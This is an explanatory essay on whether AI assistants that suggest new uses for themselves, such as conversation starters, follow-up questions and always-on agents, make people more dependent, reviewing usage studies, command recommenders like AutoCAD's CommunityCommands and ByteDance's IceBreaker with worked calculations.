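# Do AI Assistants That Suggest New Uses for Themselves Make People More Dependent?

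## Suggestion features and the meanings of dependence

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions and carry out tasks requested in ordinary language. Many now also suggest tasks that users haven't asked for. Whether these suggestions make people dependent on the assistant is partly a question of fact and partly a question of what "dependent" means, and the two are easy to confuse.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an announcement of 2 December 2026, gives a hypothetical example involving dots, which are assistants inside ChatGPT that keep working in the background. Someone bought a television a few weeks ago. Their dot finds that the same set now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the buyer approves. The buyer never asked anyone to watch the price, and may not have known that the shop refunds the difference. The example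 shows both sides of the question. If the shop pays, the buyer is $300 better off. The buyer has also learned that the assistant can watch prices, and might leave that job to it from now on.

A suggestion feature is any part of an assistant that proposes a use for it that the user has not asked for. Makers say they build these features because people often do not know what to ask. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, an essay on an earlier OpenAI feature, Fidji Simo described the aim as helping "even when you don't think – or know how – to ask".

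### The forms a suggestion takes

A conversation starter is a suggested first message that appears before the user has typed anything. In August 2026, ChatGPT began showing some paying users homepage suggestions that draw on their past conversations and connected tools, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). Dex, a web browser assistant, fits its starters to the open page. The examples in Dex's *Proactivity & Learning* include "Summarize unread emails" for a Gmail inbox and "Review this PR" for a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program's code. If Dex has no ready-made prompts for a site, it writes three from the page's title and address. Users can switch the suggestions off.

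Muse, the personal agent that Meta released in September 2026, has a tab of starters called "Ideas". In his review *Meta's Amusing Muse*, Siegler (2026), an investor who blogs about technology, noticed that the list kept changing. As far as he could tell, the changes depended on what he had chatted about and which services he had connected.

A follow-up suggestion is a clickable question or request that appears after an answer. For instance, a button below an answer about repotting an orchid might read "How often should I water it?" Clicking it sends the question, so the user doesn't have to think of it or type it. Clarifying questions look similar, but they only help finish a task the user has already chosen. For example, when someone starts an image from a template, ChatGPT may ask questions to refine the request.

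A closing offer is a sentence at the end of an answer in which the assistant offers to do more. In March 2026 OpenAI adjusted one of ChatGPT's models to reduce what it called "teaser-style phrasing", citing "If you want…" and "You'll never believe…" as examples. But "If you want, I can put this in a table" tells the reader what is on offer, while a teaser withholds it so that the reader has to reply to find out.

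Unrequested help is advice or work that an assistant supplies during a task without being asked. OpenAI's dots, which *Introducing dots* described in September as "always-on agents", provide this kind of help as well as proposing new tasks. In one of OpenAI's December examples, a dot spots a scheduling conflict for a user organising a volunteer event and helps to rearrange the shifts. By December, OpenAI was offering dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide and turning them on by default for Enterprise customers, so some employees will encounter a dot without having looked for one.

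Scheduled briefings are messages that the assistant composes on a timetable. In June 2026, OpenAI announced the retirement of Pulse, its separate feature for this, and told users that they could ask ChatGPT to schedule a daily briefing based on their interests and past chats. Briefings are a borderline case, because the user asks for the briefing but not for the particular items in it. In a sample card from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse*, the assistant addressed someone who had been stretching school holidays into long weekends and proposed "a smart add-on", which was to time the plans to when train tickets go on sale. Google has tested a similar app, Dreambeans, that makes a small set of personalised stories each day from a user's email, calendar, photos and searches. Hutchinson (2026), in *Google tests proactive AI guidance app*, quoted a Google product manager who had received a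 delivery notice for puppy treats and then found tips in the app for using them in training.

Some products suggest uses before the user opens anything. *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026) reports that the assistant Instinct messages people from the start to tell them what it can do. Siegler thinks this matters as much for keeping people using the assistant as for getting them started, since many arrive with one idea, try it, and can't think of another.

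### A new task, or advice on the one in hand

Some suggestions propose a new task to hand over to the assistant, while others give advice on a task the person is already doing. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) includes both kinds: Muse can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, and it can suggest a menu for a dinner party. The grocery list is a new task for the assistant because the person who saved the video had not started one. The dinner party host was going to choose a menu anyway, so the suggestion may influence which one they choose.

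Proposing new tasks may increase a person's breadth of use, meaning the number of different kinds of task they use the assistant for, without changing their opinions. Advice can change a person's judgement, as when a host who planned to make fish stew serves lasagne instead, while the amount of use may stay the same. The two effects therefore need different measurements. For new tasks, a researcher can count kinds of task and days of use. For advice, the researcher has to compare the decisions people make with and without it, including on occasions when the advice is bad.

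One message can both advise the organiser on their own task and take over a piece of the work, as when the dot points out the clash in the volunteers' shifts and then rearranges the shifts.

It also matters how much the assistant does before the person agrees. *The New Social Image* (Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian, 2026), a study of AI in the workplace, uses earlier research to divide systems into reactive, proactive and autonomous. Reactive systems wait for a command, proactive systems alert or recommend without a request but leave the action to the user, and autonomous systems act without asking for confirmation. The television refund is proactive, since the dot does the research without being asked but waits for approval before it claims anything. The study also separates suggestions based on preferences the user has stated from those based on data the system has gathered by itself. People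 are more likely to understand why a suggestion appeared when it is based on their stated preferences. When it is based on gathered data, they may not know about the pattern in their behaviour that prompted it.

### Use, reliance and dependence

Use means opening the assistant or giving it something to do. Products record it as messages, kinds of task, or active days, the number of days in a set period on which someone uses the product. Reliance means acting on the assistant's output or leaving a task to it, whether or not that is wise. Overreliance is the narrower case of accepting output that is wrong. A person can rely on an assistant for nearly everything and overrely on it very little, as long as the assistant is seldom wrong or the person catches its errors.

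Skill loss means that a person can do less unaided than they could have if they had never used the assistant. The way to look for it is with an unassisted test, which measures performance after the assistant has been removed.

From here on, dependence means reliance that a person either cannot give up without doing worse than if they had never used the assistant, or wants to reduce but does not. A person can meet one condition without meeting the other. A translator whose unaided French has decayed may be content with the arrangement, and someone whose abilities are intact may keep opening an app they have resolved to leave alone. Tests of unassisted performance would detect the translator's dependence but miss the other person's, which a researcher could find only by asking people what they want and comparing it with what they do.

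Autonomy is a person's control over what they do and how, according to standards they endorse on reflection. Relying more on an assistant does not always reduce it. Handing over a tedious chore can give a person more time for things they have chosen to do. But a stream of reasonable-sounding suggestions can reduce autonomy by filling the day with activities the person did not really choose.

People's sense of control can differ from the control they actually have, and it is easier to study. Ghosh and colleagues showed 50 participants videos of a team meeting in which the AI's competence and proactivity varied. Some participants judged the scene as if they were the person working with the AI, others as if they were a coworker. Ratings of ownership of the work, its meaning and job satisfaction were generally higher when the AI was less proactive or less competent, although the size of the effect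 often depended on which viewpoint the participant took. Because participants were reacting to an imagined meeting, the study offers some evidence about how it feels to work with a proactive assistant but hardly any about who ends up making the decisions.

Frequent use alone does not show dependence. In *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, Radochia (2026) describes what looks like heavy use. Muse searches eBay twice a day for the vintage electronics he collects, a job that used to take him 30 minutes at night, and gathers news for him every couple of hours. He clearly relies on Muse for the eBay search, and this seems sensible given Muse's current performance. He also still judged the output by his own standards. The first list was poor, so he told Muse to show only fixed-price items in excellent condition or new in the box, with the newest listings first.

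If Meta switched Muse off tomorrow, Radochia would presumably go back to searching for half an hour a night. That would be a nuisance, but it would leave him where he was before he had Muse. To call him dependent one would need to know something else, for instance that he had become worse at spotting a good listing than he would otherwise have been, or that he wanted to stop the searches and kept them running. A week's diary could not settle the matter either way. (The search was also his own idea, so it is no evidence about suggestions.)

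People can also mistake light use for independence. Someone who asks an assistant for help with the household accounts once a month has very few active days, but may still be dependent on it if they used to be able to do the accounts alone and no longer can.

### Telling lost skill from withdrawn help

An invented example shows why the comparison with never having used the assistant matters so much in these definitions. A person scores 60 on a skill test without help and 80 with an assistant. After months of regular use, the person still scores 80 with the assistant, then loses access to it and scores 52 alone.

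The fall on removal is 28 points. It is tempting to call all 28 the cost of dependence, but 20 of them are only the assistant's help coming to an end, as a cyclist slows down on getting off the bicycle. The other 8 are the gap between the old unaided score and the new one:

80 − 52 = (80 − 60) + (60 − 52) = 20 + 8

Reading those 8 points as skill lost through the assistant takes a further assumption, namely that the person would still have scored 60 after the same months without it. That may be false. People who do a job unaided for months often improve with practice. They may also get worse for reasons that have nothing to do with software, or the second test may be harder than the first. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without those months of use, so the missing number has to come from similar people who never had the assistant, ideally because a researcher assigned them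 to that group at random. Write N for their average score at the end. The split becomes (80 − N) + (N − 52), and the same 28-point fall can mean quite different things:

| Score of people who never had the assistant (N) | Benefit withdrawn | Skill lost through the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 8 |
| 66 | 14 | 14 |
| 52 | 28 | 0 |
| 48 | 32 | −4 (a gain) |

In the second row, the non-users improved with practice, so the users' before-and-after scores left out almost half of the damage. In the third, everyone's score fell to 52, so the assistant did not harm anyone's skill. In the last, the assistant slowed a decline. Researchers who test only the users, before and after, cannot tell these rows apart.

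Even a true loss of 8 points does not show that the person was worse off overall. While they had the assistant, they worked at 80 instead of about 60. Whether that gain outweighs the loss depends on how often they must work without the assistant and what is at stake when they do, so the answer could reasonably differ between a pilot and a collector of old handheld computers.

### From a suggestion to dependence

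Picture someone who has only ever used an assistant to check spelling. One morning a conversation starter beside her inbox reads "Summarize unread emails". If suggestions do lead to dependence, the path might run like this:

1. She had not thought of using the assistant for email, and the suggestion supplies the idea.
2. The assistant has picked a suggestion that suits her, and she clicks it.
3. The summary ends with an offer to draft replies. She accepts, and the conversation goes on for longer than she had planned.
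4. She asks for a summary the next morning without any prompt, and then most mornings. It becomes a habit, which she may or may not be glad to have.
5. While she is writing a reply herself, the assistant puts in advice that she did not ask for, and she changes what she was going to write.
6. Some of that advice is wrong, and she follows it anyway.
7. Months later she has to manage without the assistant, and does worse than if she had never had it.

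She could stop at any point. Many people will click a suggestion once and forget it, and others will form a habit that saves them an hour a week without losing anything they care about. Researchers have mostly studied the steps one at a time, so a high rate of clicks at step 2 is not evidence of lost skill at step 7, and an assistant that never suggested anything could also cause that loss. The steps can also happen in a different order. She could act on a wrong summary on the first morning, before she had formed any habit.

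## Why people find few uses unaided, and how software has suggested more

A new user of a chat assistant faces an empty text box, which gives little idea of what the assistant can do, whereas ordinary software has menus. White (2018) described this problem for smart speakers, which often have no screen, in *Skill Discovery in Virtual Assistants*. A speaker may be able to order food from a local restaurant, but an owner who doesn't know this will find out only by accident or by trial and error. White also mentions functional fixedness, in which people's ideas about what a thing is for limit what they try with it. Someone who bought a speaker to play music may keep thinking of it as a music player.

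Usage figures do look narrow. By December 2017, Amazon's assistant Alexa had more than 26,000 skills, meaning things it could do. In 18 months of Bing searches, White found that the 100 most popular skills took two-thirds of the clicks related to Alexa skills. *Design and Evaluation of a Command Recommendation System for Software Applications* (2011), by Li, Matejka and colleagues, reports that 90% of people who use AutoCAD, a technical drawing program, use fewer than 90 of its hundreds of commands.

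White took the concentration of use in a few skills as a sign that people need help finding skills. That may be right, but people who knew about every skill might also use only a few, because they needed no others. An architect who draws only in two dimensions, for example, has no use for three-dimensional rendering commands, even after hearing about them. To show that people are missing useful skills, a researcher has to find out which ones they would use if they knew about them.

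AI companies now make a similar case for their own products. In *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), OpenAI uses "capability overhang" to mean the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them. Its main measure is how much reasoning a model does before it answers. Among Plus subscribers, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much reasoning as the median user. But someone with a single difficult use, such as checking proofs, would also score highly on this measure. The figures on tools come closer to measuring breadth of use. Among active users of the paid Enterprise version, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% reasoning and 12% search. OpenAI adds in *AI for human agency* that its heaviest users apply AI to a wider range of tasks.

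Proactive assistants are part of the proposed remedy. Simo, in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, wrote that models could do far more than most people experienced and that 2026 was "about closing that gap". The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* reports OpenAI's plan to turn ChatGPT into an assistant that understands people's goals and offers help. As evidence of the economic benefit, OpenAI cites a survey of 9,000 workers in almost 100 enterprises, in which people who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time. But the workers who took up those features may have been the ones with the most to gain. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that more use would chiefly benefit OpenAI. This commercial motive doesn't make the claim false, but it is a reason to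 look for evidence from what people do over time.

### Whether people branch out with experience

Suggestions would matter less if people discovered new uses on their own as they gained experience. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that people who have used its assistant Claude for longer attempt higher-value tasks and are more likely to get successful answers, which seems to suggest that they do. But this compares long-standing users with newcomers, and people who got little out of Claude may have left before becoming long-standing users. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to find out whether individuals change.

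Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) did this with 11,905 users of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search chatbot, between April and September 2024. They excluded anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so that most of the people they followed would be new. They then drew about 250 people who were active on one day, 250 on two days, and so on up to 50 or more, because a simple random sample would have been mostly people who used it a few times and stopped. A language model labelled each conversation with one of nine intents, such as summarising or creating an image, and one of thirty subject areas, such as travel or entertainment.

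The researchers divided each person's active days into four equal parts and counted the different intents and subject areas in each. The counts fell by roughly 10–30% from the first part to the last among light, moderate and heavy users alike. Hicke and Tomlinson describe this as a move from exploration to exploitation, in which people try several things early on and then keep to the ones they have settled on.

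Over the six months, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of Bing Copilot tasks, while writing and editing text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. This shift toward seemingly more ambitious uses came mainly from later arrivals, who used the chatbot differently from the start. Individual users changed much less than the totals did, which suggests that learning explains little of the shift. The heaviest users also differed from others from their earliest conversations.

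A person's count can fall without their whole repertoire shrinking. Suppose someone uses the chatbot for recipes, travel, football and job applications in the first part, and for recipes, job applications and tax in the last. Their count drops from four to three, even though tax is a new use. The count would also tend to drop if they had fewer conversations in the last part. And it can miss new uses because the categories are broad. Someone who has only asked how to bleed a radiator has found a new use when they ask how to change a tyre, but both questions belong to "home and auto".

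The pattern did not hold when Hicke and Tomlinson repeated the analysis on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. Light and moderate users explored more over time, and heavy users did not change. One possible reason is that WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled version of their internet address, so three members of a household might look like one person with widening interests. WildChat's users are also unusual in doing far more programming and creative writing than Bing Copilot's. The Bing data track individuals better, so they deserve more weight, but they cover only one product during six months of 2024. The analysis also did not separate messages people typed from any suggested messages they clicked, so it cannot show how people explore without suggestions.

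Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied 139,535 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users. They split the opening message of each session into the request and the wording around it. In "Please write a Python program", the request is for the program, and "please" is part of the wording. Software converted each piece of text into a list of numbers, giving similar texts similar numbers. The researchers counted a piece as a new type when its numbers differed enough from those of all that person's earlier pieces.

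For the 2,032 people who used the chatbot over at least 15 days and in at least 10 sessions, the average totals follow two simple curves, where i is the number of sessions so far:

types of request ≈ 0.645 × i + 0.898

types of wording ≈ 1.004 × ln(i + 0.768) + 0.450

The first is a straight line, and the second flattens out quickly:

| Sessions so far | Types of request | Types of wording |
|---|---|---|
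| 5 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 13.8 | 3.5 |

Zhu and colleagues found that people settle on two or three ways of phrasing requests within a few sessions but keep asking for new things. Hicke and Tomlinson cite this work as a parallel to their own result, although the habit it describes is one of phrasing. The two studies also use "new" differently. Zhu and colleagues could count a poem about a cat and a speech for a retirement party as two types of request, while Hicke and Tomlinson would put both under text generation. So people's requests can keep changing in detail while the broad kinds of task become fewer.

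### Why early variety is weak evidence for early suggestions

Zhu and colleagues also found that people who varied their wording more early on kept using the chatbot longer. Zhu's team measured variety as the average distance between the openings of a person's first three to five sessions, on a scale where identical wordings score 0. Each extra 0.01 was associated with about 5–6% more days of use. The researchers recommend that assistants show newcomers several ways of working, such as giving direct instructions or brainstorming together, before they settle into one habit.

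The data do not show that conversation starters broaden what people do with an assistant. Zhu and colleagues measured variety in phrasing and then days of use, neither of which is breadth of use. They also say that chat logs cannot settle questions of cause.

People also chose how much to vary their phrasing. A freelance event planner whose work changes every week might phrase her requests in many ways during her first week and keep using the assistant for a year. A man who only wants questions for a pub quiz might ask the same way each time and stop when the season ends. Among thousands of such people, early variety would be correlated with long use, but showing the quizmaster ten more phrasings would not give him more work to hand over.

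Someone who thinks of a new use for an assistant has a need in mind and has put it into words, while someone who clicks a suggestion may only be curious and may never return to the task. But clicking takes so little effort that suggestions might also reach people who would never have experimented. Researchers cannot tell which effect is larger from logs of the different uses people try unprompted.

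Zhu and colleagues found one hint that settled habits can loosen. They identified 246 people who switched from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to GPT-4 when WildChat's site began to offer it. By the end of their time with GPT-3.5, their wording had become nearly uniform. After the switch, their new wording differed from their old wording about as much as a newcomer's early attempts differ from one another. But a new model is a bigger change than a new button, and these people chose to switch, some perhaps because they had a new kind of task.

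Hicke and Tomlinson think people's fixed habits create a need for "proactive interventions". Judging by their logs, many people will not find new uses on their own, but it is less clear whether that is a loss. Someone who tries a chatbot for recipes, football scores and job applications, and keeps using it only for job applications, may have learned what it is good for. Zhu and colleagues accept that reduced exploration is sometimes harmless, for instance when a routine phrasing works.

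### How AutoCAD recommended its own commands

Software makers faced this problem long before chat assistants. One early remedy was the "tip of the day", which often had nothing to do with the user's work. OWL, a system for Microsoft Office that Li and colleagues discuss, compared how often a person used each command with the average in their organisation, and recommended the commands they underused. That makes sense if everyone in the organisation does similar work, but less so if some people write contracts and others lay out newsletters.

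CommunityCommands, which researchers at AutoCAD's maker Autodesk built, used item-based collaborative filtering. This method looks for commands that tend to go together in other people's work, much as a shop might recommend batteries to someone buying a torch. The researchers had six months of command records from 16,000 AutoCAD users. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Give each command a weight for each user. The weight is the command's share of everything that user does, multiplied by log(all users ÷ users of that command). Suppose MOVE makes up 20% of someone's commands and nine in ten people use it, while HATCH makes up 5% and one in ten people use it. With logarithms to base 10, MOVE gets 0.20 × 0.046, or about 0.009, and HATCH gets 0.05 × 1, or 0.05. The rarer command now counts for more, because it reveals more about the kind of work the person does.
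2. Compare the commands with one another. Each command has a list of weights, one for every user, and the similarity of two commands is the cosine of the angle between their lists. The lists (4, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0) have a similarity of 1, because the same people favour both commands in the same proportions. The lists (4, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3) have a similarity of 0, because no one uses both.
3. Score every command that the person has not used by averaging its similarity to the ones they have. A command with similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 scores 0.4.
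4. Recommend the commands with the highest scores.

The version Autodesk released scored commands only against the ones the person had used in the current session, so the list of recommendations changed with the task. Earlier, an AutoCAD expert had spent two hours helping the researchers write 21 rules to block pointless recommendations. One rule stopped the system from recommending the Pan command to people who already panned with the mouse wheel.

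Li and colleagues first tried the method on old records, using what they call a k-tail test. They cut a person's history in two so that the later part contains exactly k commands that do not appear in the earlier part. With k = 1, a very short history might look like this:

LINE, MOVE, LINE, ERASE, MOVE | LINE, HATCH

The algorithm receives the five commands before the bar and recommends ten. If HATCH is among them, that counts as a hit. (For larger values of k, one correct command is enough.) The item-based method scored a hit for 850 of 4,033 users, or 21%, about 240 more than OWL's approach. Using only the current session raised the figure to 25%.

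Some hits mean more than others. Almost everyone in AutoCAD erases something sooner or later, so predicting ERASE is no great feat. Li, Matejka and colleagues (2015), in *Deploying CommunityCommands*, therefore worked out how likely each command was to turn up by chance. If a command makes up a share p of everything the whole community does, the probability that it appears at least once among l commands is

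1 − (1 − p)^l

In 100 commands, a user has about a 95% chance of using one that makes up 3% of the community's command use, and about a 3% chance of using one that makes up 0.03%. A correct prediction of the rarer command is therefore more likely to be new to the user. The researchers averaged this chance over an algorithm's correct predictions to judge how novel the predictions were. The correction is rough because it assumes the same odds for every user. A command for rotating solid objects is rare in the community, but a designer who works in three dimensions all day probably knows it.

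Even with such corrections, the k-tail test counts a recommendation as a hit only if the person went on to use the command without being recommended it. If another command would have saved them an hour a day but they never discovered it, recommending it counts as a miss. The test therefore measures how well an algorithm predicts which commands people will find on their own, although recommendations help most with commands they would not have found.

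### What people did with the recommendations

Li and colleagues recorded the work of AutoCAD users for about ten weeks, then sent each of them a list of commands that did not appear in their records. The 17 people who completed the study rated 30.9% of the item-based recommendations as unfamiliar commands that they would now use, compared with 14.7% of the recommendations from OWL's approach. People can overestimate what they will use, but one participant wrote unprompted three months later to say that three of the recommended commands had become part of their job.

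The next study put recommendations inside the program. For four weeks, software silently recorded the commands of 32 people who used AutoCAD full time. For two more weeks, a small panel showed them five recommendations, which they could use, dismiss or ignore. The table gives the average number of commands that a person used for the first time since recording began:

| | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
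|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations shown | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| New commands used | 9.1 | 7.8 | 17.5 | 12.1 |
| Of these, recommended by the panel before use | – | – | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Of these, never recommended | – | – | 11.9 | 9.7 |
| Forecast of new commands without the panel | – | – | 6.1 | 5.2 |

The number roughly doubled when the panel appeared, then fell back. Only week 5 differed from weeks 3 and 4 by more than chance could easily explain. The study had no control group, because professional users were hard to recruit and the researchers wanted all of them to try the panel. Instead, the researchers forecast the last two weeks from a curve fitted to the first four.

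The result is harder to interpret because people also used 11.9 new commands in week 5 that the panel never recommended, nearly twice the forecast for all new commands. Li and colleagues think people came across these while trying the recommended ones, which would mean the panel encouraged exploration more generally. But the forecast may have been too low, or people may have experimented more because they knew they were testing a new tool. In either case, less of the result would be due to the recommendations.

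Autodesk then offered the plug-in to the public. About 1,100 people installed it within a year, and 709 of them used it for more than 30 days. At first, the plug-in monitored their work without recommending commands. Li and colleagues found that users who got past this period tried an average of 21.4 recommended commands. On average, they used 14 of these at least three times, 9.6 at least ten times and 7.3 at least twenty times. Since people kept using about a third of the recommended commands they tried, it is unlikely that most of the use was idle clicking.

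The deployment figures show that a good recommender can accompany a lasting increase in the features people use, but not how much of the increase the plug-in caused. The deployment had no control group either, and its users had gone looking for a tool that recommends commands. Some of the commands may also have been familiar already. When testing the algorithm on old records, the researchers had excluded anyone with fewer than 2,000 logged commands, because a short record makes familiar commands look unused. The public version could start recommending after as few as 200. Half of all the adoptions came in the first 19% of the time people had the plug-in, perhaps because some users were returning to commands they already knew, though early enthusiasm would produce the same pattern. The figures also don't show whether anyone's drawings got better or took less time.

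### Predicting the next skill or the next question

White applied the same general idea to Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant, using five months of records from Microsoft employees who had volunteered to try a smart speaker. The skills people used varied with the situation. They mostly played sleep sounds at home in the evening and at night, while their use of a productivity skill followed a quite different pattern. White trained a model on the first 16 weeks of data to estimate which skills a person would use in a given situation, then tested it on the last two weeks.

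The measure of success was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen case in which the person used a skill higher than a randomly chosen case in which they did not. Suppose the model gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two cases of use, and 0.6 and 0.1 to two cases of non-use. It ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, because 0.9 is higher than both 0.6 and 0.1 while 0.4 is higher than only 0.1, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

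A model based only on each skill's popularity scored 0.651. Adding information about the situation raised the score to 0.786, and adding information about the individual, such as how often that person had used the skill before, raised it to 0.918. Better suggestions in this design relied on more personal data, and White accepts that they depend on what users agree to share. Calendars and recent web searches were among the most informative signals.

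Some of that accuracy must come from repetition. A person who plays sleep sounds every night will probably play them tonight, and would learn nothing from a suggestion to do so. White therefore tested the model separately on people's first recorded use of a skill in Cortana, and the AUROC was still 0.894. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to suggest new uses, but as in the k-tail test, the model was predicting choices that people made anyway. White did not show recommendations to some users and withhold them from others.

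A system can also have a high AUROC and still make many poor suggestions, because the measure doesn't reflect how rare use is. About a fifth of the cases in White's test data were cases of use, but in a catalogue of 26,000 skills, almost all are irrelevant at any given moment. Even with a low rate of false alarms, bad suggestions would far outnumber good ones. On a speaker, each bad suggestion might also interrupt a conversation.

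*Enhancing Discoverability in Enterprise Conversational Systems with Proactive Question Suggestions* (Shen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes Adobe researchers' work on a text assistant for the company's Experience Platform, which businesses use to manage customer data and marketing. In one example, a new marketing employee asks, "How is profile richness calculated?" The assistant explains the metric at length, but the employee may still not know what to do with the answer. The system therefore suggests follow-up questions, such as how to monitor and manage the metric and what happens if the company exceeds its allowance.

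To decide what to suggest, the researchers looked at what users had asked next in past sessions. In 30% of cases, the next question expanded on a related topic, and in 11% it followed up on the answer itself. In 36% it was unrelated to what came before, which limits how far suggestions based on the last answer can anticipate people's needs. The system then prompted a language model to write questions of the first two types, giving it the person's earlier questions, the latest answer and relevant help documents.

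Ten people who knew the platform compared these suggestions with simpler ones across 250 real interactions, without knowing which were which. They preferred the new system 33.4% of the time and the simpler one 23.2% of the time for helping someone discover features or information. For usefulness, the figures were 35.4% and 27.8%. Most of the remaining judgements were ties. This modest advantage is only over other suggestions, since no one compared the system with an assistant that suggested nothing. The judges rated usefulness by how likely they would be to choose one of the questions next, which is closer to predicting clicks than to measuring benefit. Shen and colleagues left measuring actual clicks, and whether people explored more features, to future work.

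### Learning a command and learning to delegate

CommunityCommands recommended tools that people then operated themselves. AI assistants often suggest tasks for people to hand over to them, and OpenAI sees the largest gains in "shifting from asking questions to delegating work". This difference may matter a good deal for dependence, but none of the studies above tested whether it does.

Someone who learns AutoCAD's XLINE command, which creates an infinite line, still decides where the line should go and can see at once if it is in the wrong place. They also practice drawing each time they use it. Someone who clicks "Summarize unread emails" learns that the assistant can do this, and perhaps how to ask for it, but the assistant chooses what to include. If it leaves out a message from their landlord, they cannot tell from the summary. They also get less practice at skimming an inbox for what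 matters, though testing whether people lose skills this way would require experiments that take the assistant away.

A new command takes some effort to learn, and AutoCAD users regularly returned to only a minority of the ones they tried. Handing a task to an assistant can take one click and no learning, so people might adopt suggested tasks faster than suggested commands. But they may hold back when a mistake would be expensive, as with a tax return. The AutoCAD figures are therefore a poor guide to how readily people will adopt suggested tasks.

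The contrast is not sharp. AutoCAD's commands already do work that people once did by hand. HATCH fills an area with a pattern of lines, and few architects would want to go back to drawing them one at a time. Delegating takes skill too, because the person has to describe the job and judge the result. Some delegated tasks are ones the person could never do. A tenant who can't read Portuguese loses no skill by asking for a translation of a letter, although she may become less likely to learn the language. Some suggestions also help people do the work themselves. When Adobe's marketer clicks on the question about managing profile richness, she gets an explanation and then manages it herself.

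If the argument is right, the wording of a suggestion could affect dependence even when the task is the same. A spreadsheet assistant might offer "Show me how to build this chart" or "Build this chart for me". Someone who clicked the first might be able to make the next chart alone, while someone who clicked the second would get a chart sooner but would probably need the assistant again next time.

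## How assistants choose suggestions, and what live tests measure

Roughly 20% of people who open ByteDance's chat assistant leave without starting a conversation, according to developers at the company. The developers blame what they call the first-message barrier, in which a person has a vague need but no question ready, and they design conversation starters to get people past it. This barrier probably explains why some people leave, but others presumably opened the app by mistake or were interrupted, and a better starter wouldn't help them.

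A company can find out whether its suggestions change behaviour by running an A/B test, which randomly gives users different versions of the live product. Zhu and colleagues could not tell whether early variety in people's phrasing made them stay longer or was only correlated with staying longer. Random assignment removes that doubt because, with enough users, the groups differ only in the version they get. Several companies have run such tests on suggestion features, mostly to compare new suggestions with older ones.

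### How IceBreaker writes a list of starters

IceBreaker, a system that ByteDance introduced in 2026, writes starters for each user from their own history. It works like this:

1. The system begins with short summaries of the person's past sessions. One example user had asked about AI trends, a weekend schedule, wallpapers from the anime series *One Piece*, a translation of a Latin article on philosophy and cosplay for beginners, among other things.
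2. A scoring model picks out the interests that the person is likely to revisit. To train it, the developers had a language model compare earlier and later summaries from the same user and mark the pairs in which the person had returned to the same specific interest. Two chats about travel did not count unless they concerned the same subject. For the example user, the system kept anime, cosplay and AI, and dropped the translation.
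3. A language model turns these interests into short questions, such as "Which One Piece character is beginner-friendly to cosplay?" It first learned from examples that another model had written under a set of rules, including a limit of 20 characters and a ban on medical topics.
4. Preference training then adjusts the writing model. The developers give it pairs of lists, one better and one worse, and training makes lists like the better one more likely.

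What counts as better depends on a score for the whole list, which has this form:

score(S) = (1/n) × [u(s₁) + u(s₂) + … + u(sₙ)] + λ × D(S)

S is the list, n is the number of starters in it, and s₁ to sₙ are the starters. The utility u(s) is a prediction of how well a starter will get this user to click and have further sessions. D(S) measures how varied the list is, and λ is a weight the developers choose. The first part of the score is the average utility, and the second is a bonus for variety.

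Suppose one list has three cosplay questions, each with a utility of 0.6, and the list has a variety of 0.2. Another list has questions on cosplay, AI and films, with utilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the list has a variety of 0.8. The cosplay list scores higher if λ is 0.1 (0.62 to 0.58), but the mixed list scores higher if λ is 0.5 (0.90 to 0.70).

Without the bonus, the lists tend to cover fewer interests. When the developers trained the model to avoid only lists with low utility, its starters covered an average of 2.94 categories of interest, compared with 5.28 when they also trained it to avoid repetitive lists. Retraining on newer data raised predicted utility but also reduced the number of categories, from 6.25 to 5.28. The developers think this happened because the ranking model that supplies the predictions favours a small set of interests that do well.

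IceBreaker looks for interests users already have, which makes it an odd fit for people who can't think of new uses. The user with the Latin article might have liked to know that the assistant could also help them learn Latin, but the system treats translation requests as noise. Its starters also tend to be about psychology, anime, games and entertainment, which the developers describe as easy to engage with. Because it needs past sessions, it is least useful to newcomers, who probably know the least about what the assistant can do.

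On the other hand, IceBreaker's starters covered more topics than the ones they replaced, which included generic questions such as "How to spend a fulfilling vacation?" A person can also discover a new use within an old interest. For example, someone who has only asked for anime wallpapers may not know that the assistant can find conventions, and one of the sample starters is about finding them.

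### Half a day a year

ByteDance tested IceBreaker for more than a month against the starters already in the product. Average active days rose by 0.184%, sessions per user by 0.159%, and the click-through rate (the share of displayed suggestions that users click) by 9.425%. These are relative changes, so a click-through rate of 5% would have become about 5.47%.

For someone who uses the assistant five days a week, the effect on active days is tiny:

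5 × 52 = 260 active days a year

260 × 0.00184 ≈ 0.48 days

That is about one extra active day per user every two years, assuming the effect neither fades nor grows after the test. The gain is worthwhile for the company because 100 million such users would add about 48 million active days a year, but it hardly looks like a new habit for a typical user.

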